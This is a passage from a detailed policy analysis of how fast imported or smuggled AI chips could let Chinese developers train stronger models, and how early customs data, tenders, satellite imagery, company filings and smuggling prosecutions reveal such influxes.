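Even the small influx is significant by Chinese standards. With 10,000 H200s, a developer could repeat V4-Pro's main training run in about 32 days. With 100,000, it could train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, no model reached that level before Grok 3.

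The 35 percent may be too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for the main training of two Chinese developers. They set the range low because those firms used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. H200s don't have this limitation, so 35 percent is reasonable for a well-run cluster, but at 15 percent every total in the table would fall by more than half. Training with 8-bit numbers, as most leading developers now do according to Epoch AI, could raise the totals, because the H200's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones.

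Comparing a large influx of chips with Grok 4 makes the influx look more impressive than it is, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and developers now publish much less about their training. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest training runs would use about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. In 90 days, 600,000 H200s would perform about a third of that, which would be an enormous gain for China but would not put it ahead.

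A single training run on 600,000 chips would also be far larger than any a Chinese developer is known to have done. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether to believe this. Even if the claim is true, that cluster is a twelfth of the size. The 600,000 chips would probably go to several developers and several kinds of work, so no single model would get the total in the table.

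### Gains without a new main run

Training an existing model further can take little computing time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that adapting a model for Indian languages took about 35,000 H200 chip-hours of further training on general data and long documents, 17,000 of training on selected examples and under 800 of reinforcement learning. The total of about 53,000 chip-hours would take 10,000 chips a little over five hours if the work divided perfectly.

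The list leaves out tests, failed runs and discarded versions. Even if including them made the total compute ten times as high, the project would need only about two days on 10,000 H200s. Reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model is similarly quick. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), runs on a 32-billion-parameter model took 18 to 44 hours on 256 H100s.

However, such small jobs are a poor guide to the effect of new chips, because a developer can run them on the chips it already has. New chips matter more for reinforcement learning on a leading model, which requires generating huge numbers of attempts at difficult tasks. For V4, DeepSeek trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to imitate them all. The specialists are independent, so with more chips DeepSeek can train them side by side. This, together with the few weeks xAI needed after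 its main runs, makes a visible gain in coding or mathematics within weeks of installation quite likely, if the developer has a strong model and suitable tasks ready.

Epoch AI thinks developers can also add new chips to a training run that has already begun, with some engineering effort. If a developer doubled its chips halfway through a 90-day run, the remaining 45 days could shrink to about 23. The developer could instead use the extra chips for a larger run in the same time. In either case, observers who assume that training starts only after delivery would overestimate their warning time.

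Using more computation per answer is an even faster way to improve results. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, in its longest reasoning mode, beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests. The smaller V4-Flash reaches similar results on reasoning when given more time to think, but it trails on knowledge and on the hardest practical tasks. Chips used this way could be useful within days of getting power, because a small group of servers can run a copy of the model without being part of a giant cluster.

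But this gain may not show up as a better model. Running tests takes few chips, so a developer can publish results from its most compute-intensive mode before it has enough chips to offer that mode widely. An influx of chips lets the developer serve more users, or run many more copies of the model for research or hacking. Outsiders might see higher usage limits and lower prices within weeks, while the best test scores hardly change.

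The same servers can also free older chips for training. If a developer moves its users to the H200s, any of the H800s that served them and already sit in a suitable network can start on training almost at once. Their age is not much of an obstacle, since Epoch AI found that developers were still using five recent AI chip designs for leading models a median of 3.9 years after their release. The stronger model might then be trained without any of the imported chips, and an observer watching the new servers would correctly conclude that they were only being used to answer users' questions.

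Using new chips for experiments probably matters most in the long run, but the effect shows up last. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending on computing power in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments. With more chips, a developer can run more of them at once. *Correctness vs Efficiency* tested six versions of a setting, at 44 hours each. Running them one after another would take 11 days, and running them side by side would take under two. The public sees the benefit only when the next model is released, months later. A developer that trails the leaders may need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for them, but Denain and Wu found only mixed support for this, since MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not.

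### From delivery to finished model

The totals below for 10,000 and 600,000 H200s are rough judgements based on the cases above, not the output of a forecasting model. The totals for 600,000 are for an AI model that uses most of the chips.

| Influx | Case | Installation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | Low | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| 10,000 H200s | Middle | 3 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
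| 10,000 H200s | High | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 600,000 H200s | Low | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 600,000 H200s | Middle | 11 months | 4.5 months | 15.5 months |
| 600,000 H200s | High | 24 months | 9 months | 33 months |

The low cases assume that the halls are ready and that the developer trains an existing model further. Installing 10,000 chips in one month would be slightly slower than the start of Colossus. Installing 600,000 in three months would require 0.83 GW of empty, powered space across several sites and crews working on all of them at once, which seems unlikely but possible.

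In the middle cases, the main training run takes three months and the training that follows takes six weeks. Installation takes three months for the small influx, which is what Epoch AI usually allows, and 11 months for the large one. The 11-month figure is based on Abilene, which added 412 MW between late May and the beginning of November 2026, or about 78 MW a month, with the buildings already well advanced. At that pace, 834 MW takes almost 11 months. A country that fills several sites in parallel could install the chips faster.

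The high cases assume that the small influx is held up by the kind of delay that nearly a quarter of the buyers surveyed by Futurum Group reported, and that the large one waits two years for new buildings, as at Horinger. Allowing nine months for training leaves time for experiments or a failed start.

The totals for the large influx may overstate the wait for the first stronger model, because the owner can start training before the last chip arrives. Once the first 100,000 chips are running, perhaps two or three months after delivery, the owner can use them to train a model with many times the computation of V4-Pro. That model could arrive after seven or eight months, about as soon as one from the small influx, and the full effect of the large influx would come a year or more later. Observers should therefore count from the arrival of the first usable batch, even if most of the order has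 yet to ship.

Knowing how much powered, empty hall space the developer has would do the most to narrow these ranges, because having to build a new hall adds more time than any difference in training time. Satellite images can help, though a hall full of old chips looks much the same as one ready for new ones. It would also help to know whether the developer has already tested its next design on smaller models, since those experiments would otherwise add months. Nearly all the dated evidence on delivery is American, so a single Chinese case with known dates for the first H200 rack and the first large training run would do more to settle the middle estimates than further detail about Colossus.

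## How early or late each public record shows an influx

The three views also differ on a second point, how quickly public records show an influx. For chips that move openly, much of the answer can be found by looking up release dates, which customs offices and listed companies set in advance. The signs that appear before the chips arrive have no set dates, so only past cases give an idea of their timing.

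Most official records add up everything that happened in a month or a quarter, so one release contains news of very different ages. If the period lasts P days and the figures come out D days after it ends, then:

age of a shipment when the figures appear = D to D + P − 1 days

If figures for a 30-day month are published 20 days after the month ends, an influx becomes visible 20 to 49 days after it arrives. The delay is shortest for an influx on the last day of the month and longest for one on the first.

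AI servers are valuable enough that sellers usually ship them by air, so the customs entry is dated within a few days of their arrival. The comparisons below don't adjust for this gap.

### Licences and orders

The earliest sign of a licensed influx is the permission to export. When the United States relaxed its policy on H200-class chips, the new rule was public before any chips were shipped under it. The Institute for Progress estimated from the text that exports could reach one million chips, about four times what China could make itself that year after adjusting for computing power. McGuire assumed three million for the same year. The rule gave early public notice that exports might begin, but not of how many chips would be shipped or when.

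Individual licences would narrow this down, but the Commerce Department does not normally publish them because American law generally keeps applications confidential. Outsiders hear of a licence when the seller, the buyer or an official discloses it, which may be the same day or months later.

Press reports of planned orders can come much earlier than a licence, but they can also leave out a lot. One example is the coverage of DeepSeek's planned data centre at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which draws on Bloomberg, the site would need roughly one gigawatt and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Unnamed sources have described the project since July 2026, which would give the public about 15 to 20 months' notice before partial operation begins.

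TechNode (2026) reported on September 7 that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there to answer users' requests, and has no current plan to train on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this, and nobody has disclosed a delivery date or whether the company has signed a contract.

Ulanqab would not count as an influx because the chips are Chinese. But the same kind of report could precede a large purchase of imported chips, and the warning would be as early and as uncertain. Plans also change, and an observer who has recorded Ulanqab as an inference site with Huawei chips could be slow to notice if DeepSeek later installed something else there.

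A very large order gives observers a little more warning because it takes time to fill. The Next Web points out that no supplier could equip a one-gigawatt site from existing stock. Factories would have to make the chips first, which would leave traces further up the supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, manufacturers use the processor wafers for a chip about 12 weeks before its sale, and the memory and advanced packaging about 8 weeks before.

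A surge in chip production would show up in those inputs two or three months before delivery, but the public can't watch them live. Epoch AI's component estimates, published in May 2026, cover parts used up to the end of 2025. With lags of 8 to 12 weeks, Nvidia and the other designers would typically have sold the chips containing even the newest of those parts by late March. In the same estimates, about 38 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to any buyer Epoch AI tracks. This gap fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling the memory before new American controls, but readers of the dataset could see it only some 16 months later.

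### Tenders

Public tenders have firmer dates. A Chinese public body buying servers normally issues a notice, collects bids, announces a winner, signs a contract and takes delivery. For projects that must go to tender, China's bidding law requires at least 20 days between the release of the tender documents and the deadline for bids, and requires the contract to be signed within 30 days of the award notice.

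Suppose the buyer takes ten days to evaluate the bids, both sides use all 30 days to sign, and the supplier then has 60 days to deliver. The notice appears 120 days before the servers arrive, and the award 90 days before. The evaluation and delivery times are invented, and a buyer in a hurry could be much quicker, but it is reasonable to expect a few months of warning.

A tender is an early sign of an influx only if the supplier has not yet brought the chips into the country. If the winning bidder already has the servers in a Chinese warehouse, the tender comes after the influx. Dating an influx from a tender for computing services is even harder, because the bidder may use a cluster it has run for years.

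Private companies, which do most of China's leading AI work, can also buy chips without any public tender, so tender records mainly show purchases by universities, local governments and state-owned firms. Even those purchases can be identified only if the document names the chip. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed six months of government records and counted only the chips that the available documents explicitly mentioned. It considers its totals almost certainly too low.

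### Building sites

Construction gives the longest notice of any physical sign. The best Chinese example is Huawei's Horinger campus, because Epoch AI has dated the stages of its construction from satellite images and local announcements. A hall for imported chips would go through the same stages.

| Date | Stage | Estimated computing power on site |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 |
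| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 lacks only some cooling towers | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 operating | 19,000 H100e |
| March 5, 2026 | Building 4 still below full capacity | 19,000 H100e |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 operating | 41,000 H100e |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 operating; Building 6 under construction | 81,000 H100e |
| December 22, 2026 | Building 2 operating (estimate) | 104,000 H100e |
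| February 17, 2028 | Building 6 operating (estimate) | 141,000 H100e |

Anyone who saw the ground being cleared had 20 months' notice of the first working building. But workers cleared three zones at once, and only two of them later got the amount of cooling that points to AI. An analyst in 2023 could therefore have known that Huawei was building something very big, but not how much of it was for AI chips.

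How finished a building looks is also a poor guide to when it will start running. On February 24, 2025, Buildings 1 and 4 looked almost equally finished. Building 1 was running within 107 days, while Building 4 was still short of full capacity after more than a year and had a crane over it. The images don't show why. If Huawei was short of chips, which is plausible, then an influx could have been put to use quickly in Building 4, and the year of warning from construction would have shrunk to the time it took to fill the racks.

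Missing equipment is more informative. In June 2025, Building 5 still had no cooling or backup generators, and it started up sometime before August 18, 2026. An analyst who sees a shell without generators can fairly safely rule out a large working cluster there in the next few weeks. Epoch AI also uses permits where it can get them. At Horinger, it used a similar record, a local government announcement that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. This agreed with an image from August that showed little construction activity, so Epoch AI could forecast the start of operations about three months ahead.

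Analysts rely on small clues in satellite images to tell when a building started operating. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch AI looks for these smears on the cooling towers, for condensed vapour above them and for cars parked outside. These clues show only that the start fell between two images. Building 5 was unfinished on May 12 and operating on August 18, so it could have started on almost any of the 98 days in between. The estimated computing power of the whole site nearly doubled during that time.

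Publishing the reading adds more delay. When Epoch AI updated its Horinger page on November 6, the latest image was from August 20, 78 days earlier. Anyone who learned from that page that Building 5 was running learned it between 80 and 178 days after it started. The timeline has an even longer gap earlier, with no dated reading for the 267 days between June 2025 and March 2026.

Most of this delay comes from deciding which sites to watch, rather than from the limits of satellites. Commercial operators will photograph a chosen site for a paying customer, and a government with its own satellites can look more often. A known campus like Horinger is easy to check regularly, but a converted factory like xAI's in Memphis, which went from the start of work to about 100,000 running chips in a little over four months, could pass through every stage between two images as far apart as some of Horinger's.

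### Customs tables

Once chips cross a border, the first public record is usually a monthly trade table. Taiwan's is the natural one to check first because companies there package nearly all advanced AI chips. Its finance ministry usually publishes export totals within about ten days of the month's end, and details by product and destination may take a little longer.

In the spring of 2025, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim noticed that Taiwan had exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March, 366 percent more than a year before. Tom's Hardware reported this before the middle of May, at most about 75 days after the earliest of those shipments. It was still unclear whether Malaysia was building cloud data centres or passing chips on to China, so Heim had quickly identified a flow but not yet an influx.

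Mainland China publishes its monthly trade data in two steps, first the totals for all goods and then, about a week later, the breakdown by product. Chip shipments can be identified only in the breakdown. SMM's *China's Q1 2026 Trade Surpasses 11 Trillion Yuan, Up 15% YoY* (2026) carried the March totals on April 14. TrendForce's *China* (2026), a page from a market research firm, had the October totals by November 10, and TrendForce had the October breakdown by November 18. At that pace, an October shipment was between 18 and 48 days old when the figures for its product category appeared.

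The start of the year is an exception because China publishes its January and February trade figures together. In 2026 the combined totals came out on March 10, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade up 18.3 pct in first two months of 2026* (2026). A shipment that arrived on January 1 therefore first appeared in the totals 68 days later, and the product detail was still to come. An importer who wanted to stay unnoticed could gain time by taking delivery at New Year.

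Hong Kong's trade figures matter because so many electronics pass through the city on the way to the mainland. The Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *Schedule of Regular Press Releases on Statistical Data, January to December 2026* sets the release dates for the whole year. The trade figures normally come out towards the end of the following month, so a shipment is roughly four to eight weeks old when it appears in them.

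The United States publishes its trade figures later. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) scheduled the February 2026 figures for April 2 and the March figures for May 5, 33 and 35 days after the end of each month. Its dates for the June and August figures imply lags of 35 and 36 days. American trade figures may matter more now, because an American laboratory must check licensed H200s before they go to China. If whole shipments pass through the United States for this check, they should appear in the figures as both imports and exports.

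A calendar is only as reliable as the office behind it. After the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the bureau needed months to catch up, as its notices from BEA (2025), BEA (January 2026) and BEA (February 2026) record:

| Month covered | Original date | New date | Days from month's end to new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 4 | January 8 | 69 |
| November 2025 | January 8 | January 29 | 60 |
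| December 2025 | February 5 | February 19 | 50 |
| January 2026 | March 5 | March 12 | 40 |

A shipment on October 1 took 99 days to appear in the public tables, about five weeks longer than planned, although nobody had hidden anything. If an influx of chips had arrived that month, the extra delay would have equaled most of the time needed to install them.

Statisticians also revise published figures. The June 9 revision of the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026) changed goods figures as far back as 2021. Revisions probably matter little for warning, since a sudden flow worth billions of dollars should be visible in the first version. They matter more to analysts who look for small gaps between two countries' records of the same trade. These analysts also have to wait for the slower country to publish, so they can't compare Taiwanese exports with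 American imports until the American figures are out.

### What the product codes hide

Customs offices have no category for AI chips. Countries share a system of six-digit product codes, and the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses three of them to follow AI hardware. Code 8471.50 covers processing units, including many servers. Code 8471.80 covers other computer units, and 8473.30 covers parts. All three also cover ordinary computer equipment, and some AI products fall under other codes.

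Two customs offices can even put the same goods under different codes. These are the American and Taiwanese records of Taiwan's sales to the United States in July 2025, in billions of dollars:

| Code | American record of imports | Taiwanese record of exports |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| 8471.80 | 1.02 | 4.63 |
| 8473.30 | 2.96 | 4.79 |
| Sum of the three | 12.92 | 13.28 |

The two records barely match line by line, but their totals differ by less than 3 percent. An analyst who watches only the first code might raise a false alarm or miss a real influx recorded under the second. Watching all three codes together is safer, but it includes more ordinary computers, which makes a moderate influx harder to see.

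A large enough jump is still visible in these codes. Imports under them by mainland China and Hong Kong rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $12.1 billion in April. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia could sell its H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, until the American government banned it that April. A rush to buy before a ban is a plausible explanation, though the codes alone can't separate H20s from other servers. On the normal timetable, the mainland's share of the jump was public by about April 20, when the earliest March shipments were about seven weeks old.

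More detailed codes exist, but each country has its own. Waugh, in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, built a tool that uses a language model to identify which ten-digit American codes cover goods that go into AI infrastructure. Such a tool takes time to build, but an analyst can then run it on each new release within hours. Once the tool exists, the codes need not add much delay, though they still leave doubt about what the goods were.

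### Quarterly revenue

The seller's accounts cover a longer period than customs tables do. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its quarters close in late January, April, July and October. The quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 had 91 days, and the company reported on it on November 17, 23 days after the close:

sold on the last day of the quarter: 23 days old
sold on the first day of the quarter: 23 + 90 = 113 days old

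If sales ran evenly through the quarter, the average age was 68 days.

Nvidia's quarterly results give slightly more warning than their timing suggests. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia often makes its sale well before the finished server reaches a data centre. If assembly and delivery take 30 days, the last sales of the quarter become public a week before the servers arrive, and the first sales become public 83 days after their servers arrive. Nvidia also forecasts its revenue for the next quarter. If it expects large sales to a restricted state and says so, the forecast gives warning before the chips arrive.

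Sellers report only once a quarter, so their reports can show an influx late. If a restricted state receives its first big batch of chips in the second week of a quarter, customs offices will publish two or three monthly tables before the seller reports. If the batch arrives in the last week, the report follows quickly but includes only a few days of the new sales, which may look insignificant. The full effect appears in the next report, 91 days later.

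### The time analysts need

Few people read customs codes or company filings, so most observers would see an influx in an analyst's dataset. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists the latest update of its chip sales data as November 24, 2026, only a week after Nvidia's report. But Epoch AI presents its figures by calendar quarter, and Nvidia's quarters don't match the calendar. Nvidia's sales for July to September weren't fully reported until November 17, because August and September belong to the Nvidia quarter that closed in October. If the update included that report, the sales in the July-to-September figure were between 55 and 146 days old when it was published.

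The data become more outdated until the next report. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* date from January 28, 2026, when Nvidia's published revenue ran only to late October 2025, so the newest sales figures were about three months old. Epoch AI flags quarters that company reports do not yet fully cover, and 9 of the 127 records had that flag at the time.

Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters into calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This is reasonable for a market that grows steadily, but it hides a sudden influx. If a company sold nothing to a restricted state for two months and then 90,000 chips in the third, the method would record 30,000 in each month. Anyone who later used the data to reconstruct events would date the start of the influx two months too early and put peak monthly sales at a third of the true figure.

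The first estimate may also be wrong. Epoch AI made two large corrections in early 2026, according to its *Changelog*. In January, it raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPU chips by 36 percent after improving its assumptions. In March, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon. Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia figures, which matter most here. Still, an observer who wants a settled number may have to wait months after the first estimate appears.

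Epoch AI's other dataset, on chip imports, has a longer lag. The *Geopolitics of AI* page dates its launch to October 27, 2026 and an update to November 12. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the data at launch included the first half of 2026. Shipments from that half-year were then between 119 and 299 days old, although customs offices had published most of the underlying tables months earlier. A new dataset takes longer to prepare than an update, so future lags will probably be shorter.

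Other analysts vary widely in how quickly they publish. The *中国总体贸易月度监测报告* (2026), from a Beijing university laboratory (对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室), covers February's trade and is dated March 24, just 24 days after the month ended. The laboratory can publish quickly because it fills in the same tables every month, but those tables lack detail. The largest export category, electronic equipment, made up 46.7 percent of all Chinese exports, so it is too broad for AI servers to stand out. The Federal Reserve's note appeared in February 2026 with data that ended in July 2025. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* used trade records from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which were 260 days old when the analysis came out in September 2026.

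The slow studies addressed harder questions, and none was designed to give warning. Heim needed weeks at most, which is a better guide to how quickly an influx can be recognized. An analyst who had decided in advance which codes to watch and how big a jump would count could probably cut the recognition lag for openly traded chips to a few days. Without that preparation, the examples suggest a lag of anywhere from a month to most of a year.

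### The lags side by side

In the table, "typical lag" means only the publication lag, except in the rows for Epoch AI's datasets, where it also includes the analysts' time.

| Sign | Earliest appearance relative to arrival | Typical lag | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in licence policy | Months before | Days | A permitted sale from a real one |
| Press report of a planned order or site | 15 to 20 months before operation (Ulanqab) | Unknown, depends on leaks | A plan from a signed contract |
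| Public tender | About 4 months before | Days | New imports from chips already in the country |
| Construction in satellite images | 20 months before operation (Horinger) | 80 to 178 days (Building 5) | AI halls from others, until the cooling is in |
| Local completion filing | Up to 3 months before | Days | A full hall from an empty one |
| Taiwanese exports | About 10 days after | 10 to 40 days, perhaps more for details | The first destination from the final one |
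| Mainland Chinese imports by product | 18 days after | 18 to 48 days, longer for January | AI servers from other computers |
| Hong Kong trade | About 4 weeks after | 4 to 8 weeks | Local use from re-export |
| American trade | 33 days after | 33 to 70 days, up to 99 after the shutdown | AI servers from other computers |
| Nvidia's revenue | A week before, if server assembly takes a month | 23 to 113 days after the sale | Early from late sales within the quarter |
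| Epoch AI's chip sales data | 55 days after | 55 to 146 days | Installed chips from stored ones |
| Epoch AI's chip imports data | 119 days after | 119 to 299 days | Chips in use from chips in a warehouse |

In the middle case for 10,000 H200s, installation takes three months and training takes four and a half. The monthly customs tables would normally appear before training began, but the slowest figures in Epoch AI's imports data would appear after the model was finished. In the fastest case, where the whole process takes two months, Chinese import figures would usually still arrive in time, but American trade figures and Nvidia's revenue figures might not.

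## Smuggled and rented chips: how long they stay unseen

These lags apply only to chips that appear openly in official records. Smuggled chips are discovered when investigators catch someone or someone talks, and neither happens on a predictable schedule. Rented chips never cross the restricted state's border, so its customs office has nothing to record. The late view depends on these two routes, and how long they hid earlier influxes is the best guide to how long they would hide the next one.

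### How much China has smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the flow at each point with a separate simulation that repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs.

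The diversion simulation starts from a list of public cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. They add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. A rough version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, looks like this:

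Supermicro 106,000 + Megaspeed 56,000 + all others 30,000 = 192,000 H100e
192,000 × 80 percent (accuracy of reports) ÷ 25 percent (share detected) = 614,000 H100e

The simulation's median is 530,000. The rough version gives about 1.5 million if the share detected is 10 percent, and about 190,000 if it is 80 percent. Those two figures span almost all of the simulation's published range, so the answer depends almost entirely on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its 25 percent partly on loose analogies with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent.

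The resale simulation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,565 chips give about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks roughly 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which raises the total to about 144,000. This is close to the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated for the same year. But Epoch AI borrowed much of their method, so the agreement is only weak evidence that either estimate is right.

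For the whole period, the resale simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combines the two simulations by averaging their draws, which narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only if the simulations' errors are independent, but five small cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be ones that Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval, though smuggling would be substantial even at the interval's low end.

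### Why most detection comes too late

The 25 percent is the share of smuggling that is eventually detected, which can take years. Epoch AI explains that detection is easier than interception, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about their earlier deals.

Inspectors can have a good chance of uncovering a smuggling operation and still get almost no warning. Suppose a smuggler sends one shipment a month for 20 months, and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of spotting each. The chance that they spot at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, and that one may lead them to records of all the others. But if they spot only the twentieth, they learn of the first shipment 19 months late.

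Customs officers sometimes intercept shipments of AI chips. In Malaysia, they stopped 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport on October 15, 2026, and announced the seizure 13 days later (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026). Malaysia had begun requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips the year before (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). At eight chips each, the servers would have held 240 chips. Officials have not named the destination, so the seizure is not evidence of a flow to China.

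### How long known cases took to surface

The Supermicro case has the best dates. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent them on towards China. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). The only servers that prosecutors explicitly say reached China were worth $510 million and went there in April and May 2025. If they contained the same mix of chips as the rest, they held about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e.

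The public therefore had to wait 9.5 to 11.5 months. Installing 10,000 H200s and training a model with them takes 7.5 months by the middle estimate, so a developer that received these servers could have finished a model two to four months before the indictment. American officials knew sooner. Epoch AI notes that they had put shipments to the intermediary on hold long before the indictment.

The gap between officials and the public is even clearer with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's count of the servers at Megaspeed's sites came to the equivalent of 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips would be about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that any of them went to China, and Epoch AI's simulation allows for anything from none to all.

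The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Singapore had opened its own investigation that February into possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Yet the American government did not confirm its investigation until November 16, 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia had put Megaspeed in the headlines.

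Smuggling may go unrecognized even after part of the government has received reports of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was passing Nvidia technology to China.

Reporters uncovered the black market inside China much faster. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had entered the country since April, when the United States banned sales of the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Selling these chips is legal within China, and the sellers need customers, so a journalist can find them and ask what they have in stock. The oldest deliveries were at most four months old when the report came out, so it would have given some warning of a model in the middle case.

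The same report repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers, so the public may have seen signs of this flow eight months before the indictment, with no way to tell how large it was or who had bought the chips.

The biggest known case involves processors made by TSMC rather than Nvidia chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found one of these processors in a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip, although American rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million.

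Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two of these processors. Researchers at DeepSeek judged that it performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Two million processors could therefore supply as much as 600,000 H100e, about the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips. The real figure is lower, since some processors fail during assembly and each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. The delivery dates are poorly known, but this many processors would have taken many months to make, so Huawei had probably had the first ones for a long time when TechInsights opened the chip.

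Investigators have also searched trade and purchase records for the names of banned chips. In *Covert Compute*, published on September 9, 2026, C4ADS counted 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found at least 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments with the same kind of search.

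Such searches have so far found very little. The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million. At the Supermicro price per unit of computing power, that would buy about 760 H100e, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI thinks China smuggled. The searches are good evidence that banned chips get through, but they are nearly useless for detecting a large influx.

| Case | Size | When the chips moved | First public account | Gap |
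|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian airport seizure | 30 servers | October 15, 2026 (stopped) | October 28, 2026 | 13 days |
| Chinese black market, Financial Times | About 44,000 H100e | April to July 2025 | July 2025 | Up to 4 months |
| Shipments found by All Eyes on Wagner | $642,060 | Partly July and October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 to 11 months for the dated ones |
| Supermicro servers | About 29,000 H100e | April and May 2025 | March 2026 | 9.5 to 11.5 months |
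| University purchases, C4ADS | 56 chips | July 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | 7 to 14 months |
| Shipments found by C4ADS | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 | September 2026 | 8 to 44 months |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Up to 111,000 H100e | 2023 to 2025, if at all | Late 2025 | Weeks to over 2 years |
| TSMC processors in Huawei chips | Up to 600,000 H100e | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | Unknown, probably over a year for the first |

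Some recent cases are missing because public accounts of them do not date the shipments. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips (*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). In October American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers (*Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, Law360).

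The table includes only cases that surfaced, so its gaps probably make hidden chips look easier to spot than they are. If Epoch AI's 25 percent is about right, about three-quarters of smuggled chips have no gap to measure yet. The late view therefore looks correct for the public about most smuggled chips. It is less certain for governments, which had suspicions about both Supermicro and Megaspeed long before publishing anything.

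### What Malaysia's trade figures showed, and when

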